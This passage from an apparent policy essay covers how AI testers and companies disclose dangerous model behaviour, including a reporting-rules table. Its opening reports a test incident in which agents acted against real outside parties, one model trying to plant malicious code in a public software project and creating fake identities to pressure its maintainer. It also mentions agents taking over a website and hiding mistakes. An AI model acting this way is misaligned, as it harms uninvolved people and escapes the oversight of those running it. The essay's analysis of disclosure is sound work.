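AISI published its own mistake much faster. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a hacking test 122 times on seven models. It gave the agents live internet access and switched off the models' usual protections against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code.

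AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute published a report around 4 August, although it still did not know whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. It said it did not wait because the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

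The analysis published on 23 October was a follow-up. AISI (2026) explains that it had spent the intervening weeks making its tests more secure and investigating why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic published a separate analysis the same day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in replays of the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with at most 13% for three other models. The first report could not have included the findings from these extra 11 weeks.

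AISI had an easier decision than OpenAI because it caught the problem within days, had no unpatched government website to protect, and sells no models. Admitting that its own test had got out of control was presumably still embarrassing. Even so, other testers could do as AISI did and report the basic facts within a week, then explain the causes later.

### Telling the government before the public

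When a model has a dangerous ability, there may be no single vendor to warn. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies and independent researchers report such abilities to a central coordinator, preferably in the US government, before the public learns of them. The proposal is based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and interviews with 66 experts.

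Under this system, the finder would send evidence to the model's developer and the coordinator. The coordinator would assess each report and pass serious ones to the agencies responsible for the area at risk. If a model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, for example, those agencies might ask DNA synthesis companies to improve their screening. Meanwhile, the developer could restrict the model or delay its release.

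The head start is useful only if attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. The proposal therefore suits an unreleased model much better than one that anyone can download. The proposal also needs clear definitions, and many of the experts thought the existing ones were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies might report too much to avoid liability, or too little if they fear the law won't protect them.

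A government that receives such reports might also use the reported abilities for its own attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could credibly signal to other countries that it does not intend to. Other countries may doubt such signals about hacking, because some agencies that defend computer systems also break into them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also covers only US companies, law and government, so its proposal would not have given Australia a faster warning about Medicare.

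Anthropic followed part of this approach with Mythos Preview. It discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials before announcing them. But it did not brief the heads of technology at federal agencies until 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Some of the people responsible for defending government systems may therefore have learned of the danger when the public did.

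Companies also have to consider how the government will react. According to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026), the June 2026 order against Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's Mythos model, and more than 50 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that they made it harder to stop attacks. The government may have had good reasons it did not publish, but companies have less incentive to volunteer a report if they expect it to lead to a sudden ban.

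### What companies have to report

Some reporting is now compulsory. These are the main arrangements in the US and Europe:

| Arrangement | What companies report | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (voluntary, for members) | Flaws, threats and worrying abilities | Other members |
| California's frontier AI law | Assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally | The state's emergency office, usually every three months |
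| California's frontier AI law | Critical safety incidents | The same office within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code | Safety reports on the most capable models | The EU's AI Office, before release |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code | Serious incidents | The AI Office, "without undue delay" |
| US framework (voluntary) | Access to the most capable models | The federal government, up to 30 days before release |

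California also requires companies to publish a report with each new frontier model, but lets them redact it to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, companies must describe what kind of material they removed and why, which lets readers question a redaction without seeing the removed material.

According to Lawfare in October, the US framework comes from a June 2026 executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it deals with private access to information. Neither guarantees that the public will eventually learn of a dangerous ability.

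The European rules have the clearest deadlines for incidents. Companies that sign the EU code promise to report cybersecurity incidents within five days and serious harm within 15, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. OpenAI has signed the code and filed a report about the German wiki, but the European Commission would not confirm when it arrived. The deadlines also depend on when the days start to count. If they started for the Medicare breach only when OpenAI had finished validating the facts, a slow investigation would not make the report late.

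California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably falls outside it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. That is largely true of minor misbehaviour, such as hiding a mistake, but less convincing for agents that take over someone else's website, because the EU code already covers serious incidents.

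### Outside testers' right to publish

Most of these rules govern what companies report and do little for outsiders who want to publish their own findings. California protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but not independent testers.

The EU code does more, committing companies to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to sue them for testing the models or publishing the results. Evaluators have to meet several conditions, such as following the company's disclosure procedure and not misusing private data. The procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would significantly increase a large-scale risk. For most findings, this limit works much like Project Zero's deadline for software flaws.

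However, the code is voluntary, and the exception applies to the most dangerous findings, where outsiders are also least able to check the company's judgment of the risk. If the company agreed it was safe, evaluators could still report that the evaluation took place and its overall result, while withholding the method.

Government testers have more standing, but they also depend on companies' cooperation, since no British law requires companies to give AISI their unreleased models. AISI published an unflattering account of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within a week of the July incident, and both companies responded with their own accounts. A small testing firm that gets most of its income from one AI company would find it harder to publish such an account, even if its contract allowed it.
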